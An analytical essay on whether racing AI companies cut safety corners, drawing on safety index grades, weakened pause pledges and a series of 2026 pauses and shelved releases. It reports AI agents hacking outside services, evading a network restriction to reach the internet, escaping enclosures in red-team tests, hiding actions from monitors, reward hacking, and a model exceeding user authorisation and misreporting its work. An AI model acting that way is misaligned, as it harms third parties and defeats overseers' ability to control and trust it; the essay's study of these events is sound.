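| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F |
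| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F |

The three companies that usually compete for the lead hold the top three places. OpenAI narrowly leads on risk assessment because it tests for more dangers and works with more outside testers. The reviewers found that xAI had published no results on whether its models could automate AI research and had no procedure connecting its danger thresholds to model release decisions. The three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published no safety framework.

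The leading companies also got poor grades. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. At OpenAI, the leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, the reviewers couldn't tell which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Even at the companies with the best written rules, the final decision rests with the kind of people whose appetite for risk is in question.

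Published reports on individual models show a less regular pattern. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but didn't publish its model card, a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests, until the following month. That spring, Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI and released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. In October 2026, still under pressure from Anthropic and OpenAI, Google released Gemini 4 Argon with what Mowshowitz, in *AI #190*, called "a robust safety report". Google was chasing the leaders both times, so being behind can't explain the improvement.

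Grades for documents may reveal little about how models behave, which independent testers have also begun to measure. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker that the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026 to compare models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 did it 4.1 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

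These results seem to favour the leaders, but Google did best on another benchmark. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material the models were processing, and compromised Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks only 2.3 percent of the time. Google's best and worst results came from different models, so models from the same company can differ as much as models from different companies. Customers also dislike models that cheat on tasks, so a low rate of reward hacking may reflect good engineering to satisfy customers as much as concern about catastrophe.

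### How much nine companies can tell us

If safety grades were unrelated to a company's position, the three leaders would have a one-in-84 chance of getting the top three grades, so the gap is probably not a coincidence. But nine companies are too few to show what causes it, and they are not independent cases, because the three Chinese companies share a regulator and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

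The index also measures openness more reliably than caution. It relies mainly on what companies publish, and the Future of Life Institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Four of the five lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, didn't answer its survey. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own outlook. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe.

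Changes over time would be better evidence, because each company could be compared with itself. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) found a clear divide between the same top three companies and the rest. By the following July, grades had fallen for three of the five trailing companies it had graded, compared with one of the three leaders. With so few companies, a difference at least that large would arise by chance half the time.

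The changes in individual companies' results are also inconclusive. DeepSeek no longer had one of the ten most capable models when the institute chose its companies in April, and its grade fell from D to F, which fits the idea that falling behind makes a company careless. But Meta, which was also behind, rose from sixth to fourth place after publishing a more detailed framework. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C means little, since it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The index had also added two indicators and a new reviewer. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, but it had answered the earlier survey and not this one.

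The leading companies also disclosed the most serious incidents of 2026. This is some evidence against the view that danger comes mainly from trailing companies, although the leaders have the most capable models and may be better at noticing and reporting problems. Trailing companies also do not always rush. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

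### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies have started to write their competitive position into their safety rules, which gives more direct evidence of how rivals affect them. Under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic no longer promises to pause unless it has a significant lead, so the promise does not bind it when it is level with its rivals or behind them.

At most one company at a time can have a significant lead, so even if every company adopted Anthropic's rule, it would bind only that company, and in a close race it would bind none. With Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on one index and three points apart on another, it's unclear which company, if any, would have had to pause in November 2026.

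In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, whether or not that developer is ahead. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

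The argument for the clause is reasonable when the danger is misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, refusing to help them protects fewer people. The argument is much weaker for a system that might escape human control, because a second dangerous system adds its own risk. The clause's requirement not to increase the overall risk should rule out releasing such a system, but OpenAI itself would judge whether the requirement was met.

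Anthropic's founders could defend their rule with the argument they gave for starting the company, and that argument could be right. But a promise to stop if rivals also stop can be more useful. Three companies that each make this promise can all stop together once each can check what the others are doing. If each instead promises to stop only when it is far ahead, they may all carry on even though each would prefer that everybody stopped.

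Anthropic has moved towards the first kind of promise. In June it supported a pause if several well-resourced companies in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind also supported conditional pauses. But the Future of Life Institute points out that no company has committed to moving first, and that the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

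Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own, and some of them cite competitors as the reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. This resembles the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader cuts its precautions because a less careful rival is close behind. If that is happening, comparing leaders with trailing companies understates the harm done by falling behind, because some of it appears in the leaders' behaviour. But the pledges also became harder to keep as models approached the dangerous thresholds, so companies might have weakened them even without a close rival.

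### Other reasons for the gap

A company's age may matter more than its position. The three companies with failing grades, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, were all founded in 2023. A new company has to build its first models before it can build a large safety department, and because it is new, it will usually be behind too. But age can't explain the whole ranking, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and comes first, while Alibaba and Meta are much older and do worse. Alibaba and Meta also have plenty of money, so money alone isn't enough to earn a high grade.

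Regulation explains some of the differences. The big American companies published fuller frameworks as deadlines under new state and European laws approached. The Chinese companies mostly defer to their government's rules, a strategy for highly advanced AI that the reviewers called "complete passivity." Their low grades could reflect a different view of who should be responsible for safety, rather than a greater willingness to take risks to catch up.

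Caution might also help a company take the lead. Axios credits Anthropic's lead in June largely to its early focus on business customers, who need models that behave predictably. If reliable models win those customers, some companies may lead because they were careful.

A chief executive's attitude to AI catastrophe only loosely predicts the company's grade. Amodei fears a catastrophe, and his company came first. Mistral came last, and the reviewers found that its leaders consistently play the danger down. But Zuckerberg has called such fears hysterical, and Meta scored twice as high as xAI, whose founder, Musk, puts the chance of human annihilation at 20 percent. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Musk has always led xAI, and it has been behind for most of its existence, so its record can't show whether the problem is Musk or the company's trailing position.

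## When have AI leaders accepted a cost for caution?

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back work on their own models and gave safety as the reason. Because each decision delayed something valuable, these are the best evidence against the worry that the rewards of winning outweigh AI leaders' fear of catastrophe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much each company gave up, and on whether a leader who cared only about profit would have done the same.

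| Company | What it held back | Dates in 2026 | What had happened first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | By 20 July | New kinds of failure in limited internal use |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Its agents hacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | The same hack, and tests of a new model |
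| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | Tests of Astra's hacking ability |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Its models broke into three organisations |
| Meta | Release of a Muse model | Disclosed 15 September | Safety and security concerns |
| OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet |
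| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved 28 September | Poor results in internal safety tests |

### OpenAI's pauses

The agents that hacked Hugging Face also hacked four services that OpenAI didn't name, according to Fortune. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at tasks) on the models it planned to release. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

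OpenAI seems to have held back its largest planned run partly because it worried about what a stronger model might do. A company worried only about lawsuits could have fixed its network security and carried on. OpenAI kept the run on hold for longer, while it used smaller runs to look for evidence that its training produced well-behaved models. It also had ordinary reasons to stop. Its software had broken into other people's computers, so it could expect lawsuits and investigations, and a second break-in would make both worse. Lawmakers were already calling for new rules, and Representative Ted Lieu's office was publicising a proposed AI Kill Switch Act.

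The delay to GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of caution before harm, because Astra had no part in the hack. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rules, first published in 2023, required OpenAI to slow down until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking. The rules seem to have affected a valuable product, although OpenAI itself decided when it had satisfied them.

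The delay lasted less than four weeks. When Astra came out, Altman said it had taken "some extra time" to meet the standards, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing their task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in a simulation. The extra weeks evidently improved Astra in some respects but didn't settle whether it was safe.

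OpenAI had also found problems in a model before the public learned that July's hack was OpenAI's own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a hard problem for a long time, which gave it more chances to do something unwanted. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused internal access and built new tests.

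The trigger in September was a smaller incident. On the 20th, an agent that was supposed to be training offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Under rules OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they could show that the alert was false. If this alert had that priority, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

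OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. It used the time to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents escaped their enclosures, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws before resuming training on 1 October.

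METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found other weaknesses in a trial review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told both groups it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

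### A model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. The model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that safety always involves "a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, one such trade-off was between a model that gives up when a task gets hard and one that persists by taking unauthorised actions.

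The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a large developer shelving a model on safety grounds. OpenAI acted before GPT-6.1 had harmed anyone outside the company. However, a business would not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so concern for customers explains the decision about as well as fear of catastrophe does. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

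### Anthropic and Meta

On 31 August, in the post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cyber evaluations by outsiders and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had admitted that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, so the pause came after harm had been done. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so another break-in would have been especially expensive.

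Anthropic had been reluctant to follow OpenAI in pausing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic was founded to be more careful than OpenAI, yet it was defending its decision to carry on while OpenAI was explaining its pause.

Meta's delay is the hardest to interpret. Zuckerberg mentioned it in mid-September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, so it also helped him argue against stricter limits. If the race models are right, a trailing company has more to lose from a delay than a leader. But Meta had agreed the month before to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, and fear of another such bill could have made the delay attractive even if the company gave no thought to extinction.

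### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face hack showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

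Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments seek a global agreement. Of these, Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. He said that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. So he was offering to make a serious sacrifice only if his rivals made it too.

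Amodei gave a personal reason for not wanting to stop. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago. Jones and Bostrom included this kind of gain in lifespan in their calculations, and someone with Amodei's history might sincerely believe that delay kills people.

He also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. The argument is reasonable, though it also suited Anthropic, which was trying to catch up with OpenAI in 2023 and was among the leaders by 2026.

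Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and proposed nothing of his own. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards "the right path forward" but the details needed work, and recommended an industry-wide standards body that Google DeepMind had already proposed. Zuckerberg did not join them. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* also quotes Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who called the plan "a cartel by any other name".

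Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, thinks Amodei's concern may be genuine but doubts that it restrains him. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he writes that the call came from the company winning the race. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. The sale went ahead in November. Postponing it would not by itself have slowed research, but it would have cost Amodei something. He has not yet taken a step of that size on his own.

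Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece in The American Conservative. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. An evaluator that depends on such a contract has a reason not to upset its client.

### Why nobody would slow down alone

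By late July, AI leaders largely agreed that they might need to slow down but that no company could risk going first, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. In June, Anthropic gave this reason for declining to pause alone while calling for a coordinated pause.

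Competition law is an obstacle to a coordinated slowdown. American courts could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal restriction of output, and existing exemptions give only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, raised the same problem after Anthropic's June proposal. But the law restricts agreements, and any company may slow down by itself. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work. David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, told the companies that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by deciding not to, according to The Indian Express.

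OpenAI's experience is some evidence that a company that slows down alone loses less ground than the leaders claim. It paused in August and again in September, abandoned a release, and was still level with Anthropic in November. But those pauses lasted days or weeks. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger. A company that stopped for a year while its rivals continued would probably fall far behind.

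Governments also rejected the slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump's reason was that "whoever wins AI wins", and Beijing dismissed the idea as Cold War thinking.

### Can anyone overrule a leader?

The leaders' own companies made all these decisions, and nobody has shown that Altman, Amodei or Zuckerberg opposed them. A risk-tolerant leader would need someone else to impose such caution.

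OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but reinstated him within five days. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so the directors had to choose between taking him back and controlling a company with almost no staff. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board.

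The board's decision to remove Altman was less sudden than it looked. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who made it, testified in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in 2026, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". So the board acted mainly because it did not trust Altman, not to stop a particular model. A board that relies on its chief executive for information about risks has good reason to act on distrust alone. But staff who had seen no dangerous model had little reason to give up their jobs or shares to support the board.

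Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar power, since the directors it chooses can dismiss the chief executive, and its trustees do not gain from a rising share price. But when Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that is still true, the founders' special share would give them most of the votes needed. The trust has never publicly overruled Amodei, and it already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

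Employees have more leverage than trustees, as they showed in 2023 by saving a leader's job. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that urged Washington to support an international system capable of slowing AI development. Many of them were not asking for a halt. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. Within weeks the companies had adopted the word "pacing", and Amodei put it in his title. The letter may have made it easier for leaders to speak, but the signers were asking the government to act, and it declined.

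On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objected that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, and that objection applies to the accord too.

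Of these checks, only OpenAI's board has clearly changed a decision against a leader's wishes, and the change lasted less than a week. OpenAI's safety rules slowed Astra, but Altman endorsed the delay. Officials with legal powers have had more success on a different question, whether OpenAI's non-profit keeps control of its business. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped a plan to end that control after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have taken the company to court.
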